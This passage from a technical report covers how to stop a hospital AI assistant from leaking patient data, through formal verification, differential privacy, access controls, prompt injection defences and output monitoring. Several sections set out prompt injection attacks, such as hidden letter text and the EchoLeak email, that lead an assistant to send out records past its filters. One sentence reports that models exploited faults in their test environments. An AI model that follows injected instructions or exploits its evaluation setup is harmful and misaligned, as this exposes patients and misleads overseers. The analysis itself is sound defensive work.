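| Qwen3 30B | 133 | 232 | 21–43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 266 | 76–98% |

On this task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method did, using less than a quarter as many passes through the model. For insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky. For email addresses, the two methods sorted the prompts similarly, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

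The sampling method in this comparison also had to give limits that hold with certainty, which takes far more samples than limits that hold with 95% confidence. If a prompt produces toxic text 70% of the time, ten sampled answers are usually enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%.

The email task is closest to the hospital's problem. Each prompt gave the names and email addresses of five people at one organisation, followed by the name of a sixth. An answer broke the rule if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of such prompts were risky. The models may not have memorised all these addresses, because five addresses from one organisation are often enough to guess a sixth. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a similar effect with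 short passages from Wikipedia. The model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for articles it had never seen as for articles in its training data.

BEAVER is better at proving that a prompt is dangerous than at proving that leaks are rare. To show that a prompt leaks less than once in 10,000 answers, it would have to resolve at least 99.99% of the probability. In the toxicity test, which capped answers at 32 tokens, it left an average of more than a fifth of the probability unresolved for every model. It would do better on prompts that nearly always receive the same short refusal, but the tree grows rapidly when answers are longer and more varied. For rare leaks, 10,000 clean samples of the same prompt usually give a tighter limit, but only with 95% confidence.

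The guarantee also applies only to the exact weights and prompts tested, at temperature 1 and up to the chosen answer length. Any errors the detector makes carry over into the guarantee. The developer needs access to the model's token probabilities. Each prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes, so checking every possible prompt is infeasible. Wadhwa and colleagues instead drew a random sample of prompts, which brings back the statistical uncertainty that BEAVER removes for each prompt.

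### Limiting what a model learns from one record

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee that covers every prompt. It limits how much any one record in the training data can affect the trained model. Developers usually do this by capping each training example's influence on the weights and adding random noise at every step.

Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that reveal a certain patient's diagnosis. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

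P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. The same inequality holds for the model's answers to any prompt, because the training data isn't used again when the model answers. An attacker can therefore try as many prompts as they like without weakening the guarantee about the model.

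Suppose a hospital leaves a patient's note out of the training data, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of stating his diagnosis in reply to a certain prompt. Ignoring δ, the table shows how high that chance could be if the hospital had included the note.

| ε | Largest possible increase (e^ε) | Highest chance of stating the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in a million |
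| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |

The note makes little difference to the risk when ε is 2. At an ε of 10, the guarantee is too weak to be much use, although the real risk may be far below the limit.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. The protected record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If details about one patient appeared in five sequences, the limit for all five together would be e^10, the weak guarantee in the last row of the table. A hospital that trained a model on case notes would need to treat all the notes about a patient as one record. The noise also reduces quality, and Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary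 models from roughly five years earlier.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning general medical facts, such as which drugs treat HIV, and using them to infer a diagnosis from a list of medicines. More importantly for the hospital, it doesn't protect data that the model receives in its context, such as a patient's record from the database. BEAVER can analyse a prompt that includes the record, but only one prompt at a time. Neither method can prove that the assistant will keep that record secret whatever a user types.

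### The legal standard in Europe

European privacy law doesn't require proof that a model will never reveal training data. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

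The Board did not define "insignificant" with a number. Ordinary conversations in which a model reveals no personal data would be weak evidence that it meets the standard, because the means reasonably likely to be used to extract data include deliberate attacks. Differential privacy with a small ε would be much better evidence, since it limits how much each protected record can affect any answer. The standard also depends on the legal definition of personal data, which the European Commission proposed narrowing in November 2025.

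Even if a model meets this standard, the hospital still has to control who can obtain patients' records, which is its main problem. The opinion's test for anonymity concerns training data, but the assistant reads these records from a live database. They remain personal data however the developer trained the model.

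## Access controls that keep data out of the model's reach

Access controls are rules that programs outside the model enforce to limit which data can reach or leave the model for a given user. The argument's fifth premise was that the sensitive data are within the model's reach, and access controls can make that premise false for particular users and data. A working control also covers untried prompts, which a test run that finds no leaks can't do.

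### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer defined this kind of guarantee in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They describe a system as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state and shows each user an output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged.

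Suppose the first group is the doctors who write in the neighbour's record, and the second is one patient. The doctors enter an HIV diagnosis, and the patient then asks the assistant about the neighbour. If the doctors do not interfere with the patient, the assistant gives the same answer as if they had entered nothing, so the answer can't reveal the diagnosis.

A language model samples its answers, so for the assistant the condition has to apply to probabilities. Let x be the conversation so far, y a possible answer, and s and s′ any two versions of the neighbour's record. The condition is

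P(y | x, s) = P(y | x, s′) for every x, y, s and s′.

Every answer is then equally likely whether or not he has HIV (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the patient learns nothing about his HIV status from it. The assistant might still write "He has HIV", but it would be just as likely to write that if he did not. The guarantee holds at any temperature and for any number of attempts, even if the model has had no safety training.

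Telling a model to keep a secret gives no such guarantee, because the secret is in the context and can affect every token the model writes. The secret-word experiment showed this effect, and in the audit of system prompts, most models revealed a 16-character code they had been told to protect. If the researchers had left the code out of the prompts, the models could only have guessed it, with a one in 10 quadrillion chance per guess even if every character had been a digit.

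According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, their theory of non-interference gave a formal basis to military systems that handle several levels of secrecy. A hospital can't apply it to everything its assistant tells patients. If the assistant tells a patient which appointments are free on Tuesday, the answer depends on other patients' bookings, so in the theory's terms those patients interfere with this one. The hospital has to decide which information may pass between patients, and could then require non-interference for the contents of their records.

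### Permission checks before retrieval

The developer could give the assistant an account that opens every record and instruct the model to look up only what the user may see. The model would then decide who gets which record, and a persuasive user might change its decision. In a safer design, a program outside the model decides:

1. The user logs in, and the system stores the user's identity for that session.
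2. The user asks a question, and the model requests a patient's record.
3. A program outside the model attaches the stored identity to the request. It ignores anything the user or the model has written about who the user is.
4. The database checks whether that user may open that record.
5. If so, the record enters the context. If not, the model receives a fixed message.

A user who types "I'm the consultant on call" may convince the model, but the database still receives the identity from the login.

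The hospital's database should send the same message whether or not the person asked about is a patient. If it replied "access denied" for patients and "no such person" for everyone else, a user could find out that a neighbour is a patient there. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, if a file must not affect a user, that user always gets the reply that the file doesn't exist, even if someone has created it.

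The program should also check that the user is allowed to open the record the search tool returns, not only the one the model requested. This would stop leaks when the tool returns the wrong patient's record, unless the user is allowed to open both.

A ward doctor may open the records of 30 patients, so a check on the doctor's permissions wouldn't stop the assistant from putting one patient's results in another's discharge letter. Many assistants search for passages similar in meaning to the question, and a search across all 30 records could easily return a note about another patient with similar symptoms. The hospital can prevent this by keeping a separate search index and chat memory for each patient and opening only one patient's data in each session.

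| Measure | Leaks it makes impossible | Leaks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | The assistant gives a user data from a record that the user may not open | Misuse of records the user may open |
| Separate data and sessions for each patient | The assistant mixes up two patients' records | Notes about a relative inside the patient's own record |
| No secrets in the instructions | A user extracts a database password from the system prompt | Misuse of tools that the model can call without seeing the password |
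| No unneeded records in training | The model repeats case notes that the hospital would have used for training | Memorised text in the supplier's original model |

The first two rows hold only if the code works and the permissions are right. The third takes almost no work, because the program that queries the database can hold the password instead of the model. For the fourth, a hospital that must train on some records can use differential privacy to limit what the model learns from each one.

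Permission checks also limit how much an attacker can take. If an attacker found a phrase that made the model reveal any record it could access, they could still get only one patient's record through that patient's account. With the ward doctor's stolen password, they could get 30.

### Prompt injection

An outsider who can't open a record may be able to get it through someone who can. Suppose a patient sends the hospital a letter with instructions, in white text on a white background, to send other patients' results to an outside address. A doctor asks the assistant to summarise the letter, and the model reads the hidden text. If the model follows the instructions, every permission check succeeds, because the assistant is working for a doctor who is allowed to open those records.

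This attack is called prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases, and an attacker who types SQL commands into a web form can sometimes make the database run them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database can only treat them as data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer, the user or a stranger's letter.

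David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can make this harder by training the model to ignore instructions in documents or by marking which text is data, but Nasr and colleagues broke defences of both kinds with adapted attacks.

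The Centre's technical director advises developers to rely more on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While summarising the patient's letter, the assistant could then do only what the patient could do, so it couldn't access other patients' records. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high for a system, that system may be a poor use for a language model.

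Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Together, these let an attacker steal the data, and removing any one of them prevents this. The hospital can't easily stop its assistant from reading patients' letters or records, but it could block the assistant from contacting outside addresses in any session where it reads a patient's letter. The block would have to cover more than email, because even displaying an image from a website can send data to that site.

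### Designs that track where data came from

Some useful tasks need all three abilities. For these, researchers have adapted information-flow control, an older security method in which a program labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced a design called CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which two models divide the work. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a letter from a patient's GP and send the summary to the ward nurse. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request like this:

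1. A planning model reads the doctor's request, but not the letter, and writes a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and sends the summary to the nurse.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the letter and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
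5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the action, the data and their labels, and allows or blocks it.

Hidden instructions in the letter can make the summary wrong, but they can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads them.

Separating the two models is not enough if the plan takes an important detail from the letter. The doctor might ask the assistant to send the patient's results to the address at the bottom of the letter, and an attacker could have put a different address there. The assistant would follow the doctor's plan but send the results to the attacker. The policy can block this in step 5 because the results carry a list of permitted readers that doesn't include the attacker.

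AgentDojo is a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tools, in which some of the data contain prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model see more of the data. The system labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. When the system combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if a doctor, a nurse and a patient may read one document, and the doctor, the nurse and a secretary may read another, only the doctor and the nurse may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

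FIDES then works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data and shows the planning model only a placeholder.
2. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about the hidden data.
3. It can also open the placeholder and read the data, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label.
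4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. An action with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it. Data can go only to people who may read it.

Sometimes the planning model has to know something about an untrusted text before it can continue. For example, the doctor might ask the assistant to book an appointment if the GP's letter requests one. FIDES can require the isolated model to answer only yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer because one word leaves almost no room for hidden instructions. The number of answers allowed has to be small, because fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a four-digit code.

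### Security results and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that reads all its data directly, and ran both with and without policy checks. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, from separate runs without attacks, the share of tasks completed.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Messaging tasks |
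|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both designs. FIDES is more useful than the basic agent because it hides untrusted data, which lets it continue with tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Even so, averaged over the four groups, FIDES with policy checks completed only 50% of tasks and the basic agent with policy checks 42%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

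The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful and excluded those that the policy permitted and those that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing confidential data. A hidden instruction that makes a summary leave out a patient's allergy would fall into the last group, and it could harm the patient even though it leaks no data.

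The researchers also knew in advance where the attacks would be, and they labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital won't know this, so it has to work out which fields an outsider can write in. Any field that it wrongly marks as trusted gives attackers a way in.

The policy was meant to block many of the tasks that failed. Some banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. The hospital's staff could no longer ask the agent to follow whatever instructions are in a letter. They would have to read the letter and give the instructions themselves.

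Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the placeholders or called tools it didn't need, and better models make fewer such mistakes. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models date from 2024, so FIDES probably causes fewer failures with current ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, predicts that CaMeL will cause fewer task failures as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating the order in which events must or must not happen, so that software can check a plan before running it.

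FIDES does not guarantee non-interference, because it controls where data go but not what the agent's choice of actions can reveal. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's record and contacts an outside HIV clinic only if the patient is HIV positive. The clinic would learn that this hospital has a new HIV patient even if the message contained no patient data. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block every action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read anything confidential, and Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive.

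FIDES and permission checks also protect against different people. FIDES is designed for trustworthy users and, in its standard form, doesn't check the answers they receive. It protects a doctor from malicious instructions in an outsider's letter, but the hospital needs permission checks to stop a patient from getting a neighbour's information.

### How access controls have failed

Three well-documented failures of access controls happened at different points in the system: the software that fetches users' data, the defences against prompt injection, and a rule about confidential emails. The last two involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work emails, files and chats. NHS England decided to give Copilot to clinicians and other staff after a trial with 30,000 people (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

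In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a fault in redis-py, open-source software that OpenAI's servers used to fetch stored user data. Requests shared a pool of connections. If someone's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the reply was the type of data the second request expected, the system accepted it as valid.

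The fault became serious when OpenAI changed its servers at 1 a.m. on 20 March, causing a sudden rise in cancelled requests. For nine hours, some subscribers could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and credit card type, expiry date and last four digits. OpenAI said this might have affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, but believed that very few people's data had reached someone else. It fixed the fault and added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it.

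The language model had nothing to do with this failure, so no behavioural test of the model would have predicted it. Tests of the data-fetching software could easily have missed it too, because the failure depended on the timing of cancelled requests and was rare until the servers changed. The added check is more reliable than searching for every possible fault of this kind, because it catches mismatched replies whatever their cause.

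EchoLeak was a prompt injection that researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how an outsider could steal data by sending an employee one email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with other material and follow the instructions. It then put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent them out by trying to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

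Copilot had the same permissions as the employee, so the attack didn't need to break the permission checks. It did have to get past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites, and it succeeded. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the full repair took five months. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation.

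Similar flaws kept appearing. In June 2026, Underhill (*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026) reported one that needed a single click from the victim. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (*ReLeak*, 2026) described three more that needed no click. Microsoft has fixed all three, and Faisal (*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026) reports that no customers are known to have been affected. This history fits the British warning, because Microsoft could close each route but the assistant still combined private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out.

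The third failure involved emails that users had labelled confidential. Companies can set a policy that stops Copilot from using such emails, but in early 2026 Copilot was summarising them anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates the discovery to 21 January and attributes the problem to an error in Microsoft's code. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see, since the users had written the emails themselves.

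On that account, no data leaked. But a rule that should have kept data away from the model had failed, and *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) reports that Microsoft was still distributing the fix on 10 February. The article's writer, whose own organisation was affected, had not noticed the problem until a reader mentioned it. If an attacker had got an injected instruction to Copilot during those weeks, the data they could steal would have included the confidential emails.

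After the repair, the same writer asked Copilot about an invented project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. That reply is harmless when users ask about their own emails. The same reply from the hospital's assistant about a neighbour's record would confirm that the neighbour is a patient.

### When the permissions are wrong

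A permission check enforces only the permissions people have set, so it can work correctly and still let someone see data they shouldn't. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but many have access to far more than anyone intended. Companies share sites with all their staff, create public links, and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Microsoft describes such oversharing as one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

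These permissions were often just as broad before the assistant was introduced. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which sells software for controlling agents, told John that companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, whereas an AI agent doesn't get tired or frustrated. He said Zenity had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. Suppose the hospital has an old spreadsheet of HIV clinic patients in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody may have come across it for years, but the assistant could find it the first time a receptionist asks about one of those patients.

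The hospital should therefore review its permissions before it connects the assistant. It could also start by giving the assistant no access and add sources one at a time, which is safer than connecting everything and trying to remember what to exclude.

### Why a permission rule is easier to check than a model

Despite these failures, a permission rule is far easier to check than a language model, which cannot be tested on every possible input. The rule takes a user and a record and returns yes or no, and it gives the same result each time unless someone changes the permissions. If the hospital has 2,000 staff and 400,000 patients, there are 800 million combinations, which a computer running 10,000 checks a second could test in about 22 hours.

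Testing every combination would prove that the rule gives the intended result for each one on that day. It wouldn't find a fault like the one in ChatGPT, which was in the software that delivers the data and depended on timing. It also needs a correct list of who should have access, which people have to write. Goguen and Meseguer make a similar point about proofs. They divide the work into finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last step is purely mathematical, and engineers must still verify that the real code matches the model.

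These tasks are finite, which is a practical advantage for the hospital. Its engineers can list every route by which records reach the assistant, put a check on each, and repeat the tests when the code or the permissions change, without having to predict what users will type. If the supplier replaces the language model with a new version, the permission checks still apply, but the behavioural tests have to start again.

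How far a guarantee can be trusted depends on which part of the system enforces it. Ordinary software that engineers can inspect keeps a patient's account from opening another patient's record. But keeping the assistant from following instructions in a letter depends on a model or a filter, which can fail on an input nobody has tried. If a hospital describes both as access controls, it may trust the model or filter as much as the software.

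### Misuse of data a user may see

Access controls can't stop people from misusing data they are entitled to see. A doctor with permission to open a patient's record can ask the assistant about the diagnosis and then tell a friend. The assistant can also disclose something it shouldn't. If a nurse asks it to write to a patient's employer about sick leave, the record belongs in the context, but the assistant may mention the diagnosis in the letter. A policy like the one in FIDES would block the letter if the diagnosis carried the right label, but it wouldn't apply if the nurse copied the text into an email by hand.

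Narrower permissions reduce this risk, but they can interfere with care. An emergency doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient whom nobody at the hospital has treated before, and a rule that limits doctors to their own patients' records would block access. If the hospital allows exceptions for emergencies, a doctor could falsely claim an emergency to look up an acquaintance. The database can't verify the claim, so the hospital needs a log of who opened which record and someone to review it, as "Monitoring a model in use" explains.

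## Monitoring a model in use

A reviewer can check the hospital's log of emergency access the next morning to see whether each patient was in the emergency department at the time. This is a simple form of monitoring, which means inspecting real use, as it happens or later, to block, detect or investigate disclosures.

### Blocking a leak or finding it later

The hospital can monitor its assistant's conversations in three ways. A filter checks each answer before the user receives it and blocks any answer it classifies as a leak. An alert notifies staff of a suspicious conversation during or soon after it, so that they can suspend an account or switch off a faulty function. In a log review, staff or a program searches stored conversations days or months later.

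Among monitoring measures, only a filter can prevent a disclosure. By the time an alert reaches anyone, a neighbour may already have read a patient's diagnosis. Alerts and log reviews can stop the same leak from happening again, and they show the developer what the tests missed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company has used in its own test runs to look for attempts by a model to break out of the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Separately, Anthropic searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found faults in the set-up of some test environments. Models had already exploited those faults, though without compromising any outside system.

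A filter works only if the system holds the answer back until the check is complete. Many chat programs display text while the model is still writing, so a filter that reads only finished answers would act too late. The message that replaces a blocked answer should be worded like any other refusal, so that it doesn't confirm that confidential data exist.

Log reviews can find leaks that a filter that checks each answer separately would miss. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, by Lee, Park and Son, deals with personal details that are harmless one at a time but can identify someone when combined over a conversation. In the earlier example, three answers gave the time of a neighbour's appointment, the room, and which clinics used each room. The filter would pass all three, but a reviewer who saw that user's questions together might notice the pattern.

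### What a month of real use shows

Monitoring covers the inputs that people actually send, so the developer doesn't have to guess which languages, documents or wordings will occur. The developer can also check forecasts made before launch, as OpenAI did with its replay method. Monitoring also covers far more conversations than a test does. For the hospital, it covers a million a month, compared with 10,000 tested before launch.

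The rule of three applies to these conversations with one change. Let p be the leak rate and r the fraction of leaks that the detector catches. The probability that a conversation contains a leak and the detector flags it is rp. If conversations are independent, the probability that n of them produce no true alert is (1 − rp)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

rp ≈ 3/n

p ≈ 3/(rn).

Here, "no alert" means no alert that turned out to be a real leak. The table shows the limit for one month with no true alerts.

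| Fraction of leaks caught | Upper limit on the leak rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 in a million |
| 50% | 6 in a million |
| 18.5% (exact matching in the study by Fujita and colleagues) | 16 in a million |

Even the weakest of these limits is far below the 300 in a million from the clean test run. If reviewers confirm some leaks, the developer can still calculate a limit. For example, nine confirmed leaks and a catch rate of 95% give a best estimate of about 9.5 leaks in a million conversations and an upper limit of about 16.5.

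The hospital can draw a stronger conclusion about the month that has just ended. If there had been one leak, a detector that catches 95% of leaks would have had a 5% chance of missing it, so with no true alerts the hospital can be 95% confident that nothing leaked that month. With exact matching, up to 14 leaks could have gone unnoticed. The limit on the leak rate is looser because it also applies to future months, and an assistant that averages three leaks per million conversations will sometimes have a month without one.

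Companies already report rates this low from monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that unauthorised data transfers occurred in less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or two in a million. A developer would need 1.5 million clean tests to support the same limit. A rate found by monitoring includes only what the detector caught, so the true rate is higher if r is below 1.

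These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of r, which comes from planted leaks. For a kind of leak that nobody is looking for, r is close to zero, which is why the flaw in ChatGPT persisted while about 100 million people a week used it. Conversations from the same user or ward also tend to have similar outcomes, which weakens the limit as described for test templates.

Monitoring also provides evidence only after the model is in use. Three months of monitoring without a true alert would give the hospital roughly the one-in-a-million limit that would otherwise take three million test conversations, but any leak in that time would expose a real patient's data rather than the invented data used in tests.

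### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the hospital's assistant leaks sensitive data in 10 of its million monthly conversations. The detector catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations.

| | With a leak | Without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 |

The staff receive about 1,010 alerts a month, of which nine or ten (less than 1%) are actual leaks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the staff spend about 84 hours a month checking them, or nearly nine hours for every leak they find.

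The false alerts outnumber the real ones because harmless conversations are so much more common than leaks. In general,

share of alerts that are real = ru / [ru + f(1 − u)],

where u is the leak rate and f is the fraction of harmless conversations that the detector wrongly flags. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add half a true alert a month and do nothing about the thousand false ones. Cutting f to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to 100, but a detector that flags less usually also misses more.

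In a test of 10,000 conversations, the same detector would raise only about ten false alarms, and anyone could read them because the patients are invented. In live use, someone authorised to see real records must check the alarms.

If the hospital uses the detector as a filter, nobody checks the alerts before they take effect, and the assistant withholds about 1,000 proper answers a month. One of these might have told a doctor about an allergy. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) urges caution in medical settings because a missed detail can expose a patient and excess redaction can remove information that staff need.

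Using two detectors in sequence can reduce the number of alerts staff have to read. If a slower, more accurate model rechecked the 1,010 alerts and kept 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, staff would have about 50 false alerts and nine real ones to read. This works as long as the second detector doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### How well detectors perform

Most available detectors look for personally identifiable information, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. Hsu and Berlin (2026), who work at the technology company Cisco, compared four of these detectors, including their own, in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. They adjusted each detector so that, for any one type of identifier, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then ran the detectors on invented sentences in eight languages and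 measured what share of the sentences containing each type of identifier they caught.

| Identifier | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | not compared |
| Social security number | 92.3% | 49.4% | not compared | not compared |
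| Tax number | 85.4% | 63.7% | 39.5% | not compared |

These figures depend on what counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin had a model relabel the sentences under their own definitions, which require some sign of what a number is. The original labels had counted "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number. Cisco's catch rate for social security numbers was 24% under the original labels and 92% under the new ones, for the same outputs. Two other models reviewed a sample of the labels that the relabelling had removed and agreed with the removal in about 70% of cases.

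Detection rates also varied by language. For three types of identifier that both sets of labels included, Cisco's detector caught 100% in English but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

The 0.1% limit on wrongful flags applied to each type of identifier separately. Cisco's detector looks for twelve types, so in the worst case it could wrongly flag 1.2% of conversations, or 12,000 a month at the hospital. Three of the twelve, including patient ID numbers, had no suitable benchmark data for comparison. Hsu and Berlin say their detector can still miss identifiers and nobody should rely on it alone. On one graphics card, it could process the hospital's million conversations in under five hours.

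Catch rates are lower for data without a fixed format. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. It graded each detail by sensitivity, and the highest grade included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio, a widely used free tool that relies largely on patterns, caught 7% of the most sensitive details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught 57%, GPT-4.1 caught 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77%. For details that appeared only in part, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, Presidio caught 2% and Claude caught 84%.

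Presidio does much better on data that follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, compared four common tools with human annotations of 1,773 documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents containing a social security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. But the annotators recorded eleven types of sensitive data, seven of which no tool could detect. A hospital choosing one of these tools by its score on social security numbers would learn little about how well it detects diagnoses.

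False alarms are common in text full of numbers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio caught 75% of the personal details in tutoring conversations, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Doses and laboratory values could cause the same problem at the hospital.

*SafeGPT* (2026) reports that its filter for companies caught 68% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 79% of harmless ones in invented business scenarios. The filter was designed to overblock to protect company secrets. The test was small, since the reported rates correspond to 22 unsafe cases and 28 harmless ones. Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single alarm.

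Language models can be much more accurate at detecting secrets, at least those that appear in plain text. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of information that researchers accidentally leave in the files of their papers, tested several models on a labelled dataset. GPT-5 found all 50 passwords and similar credentials, with three false alarms, and 42 of 44 items of personal data, with 16 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 found every item of both kinds, with no false alarms for credentials and 10 for personal data.

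These tests all measure whether a detector finds an identifier, but a leak also depends on who receives it. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) reports that Presidio and Google's tool treat any match to a known pattern as sensitive. Almost every legitimate answer to a ward doctor contains a patient's name or record number, so such a tool could flag most of the hospital's legitimate traffic. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% assumed above is realistic only if the detector also takes into account who the user is. The hospital could, for example, automatically compare the record numbers in each answer with the records that the user may open. This check would catch mix-ups between patients and raise few false alarms, but it would miss a diagnosis that appears without a record number.

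### How long a problem can go unnoticed

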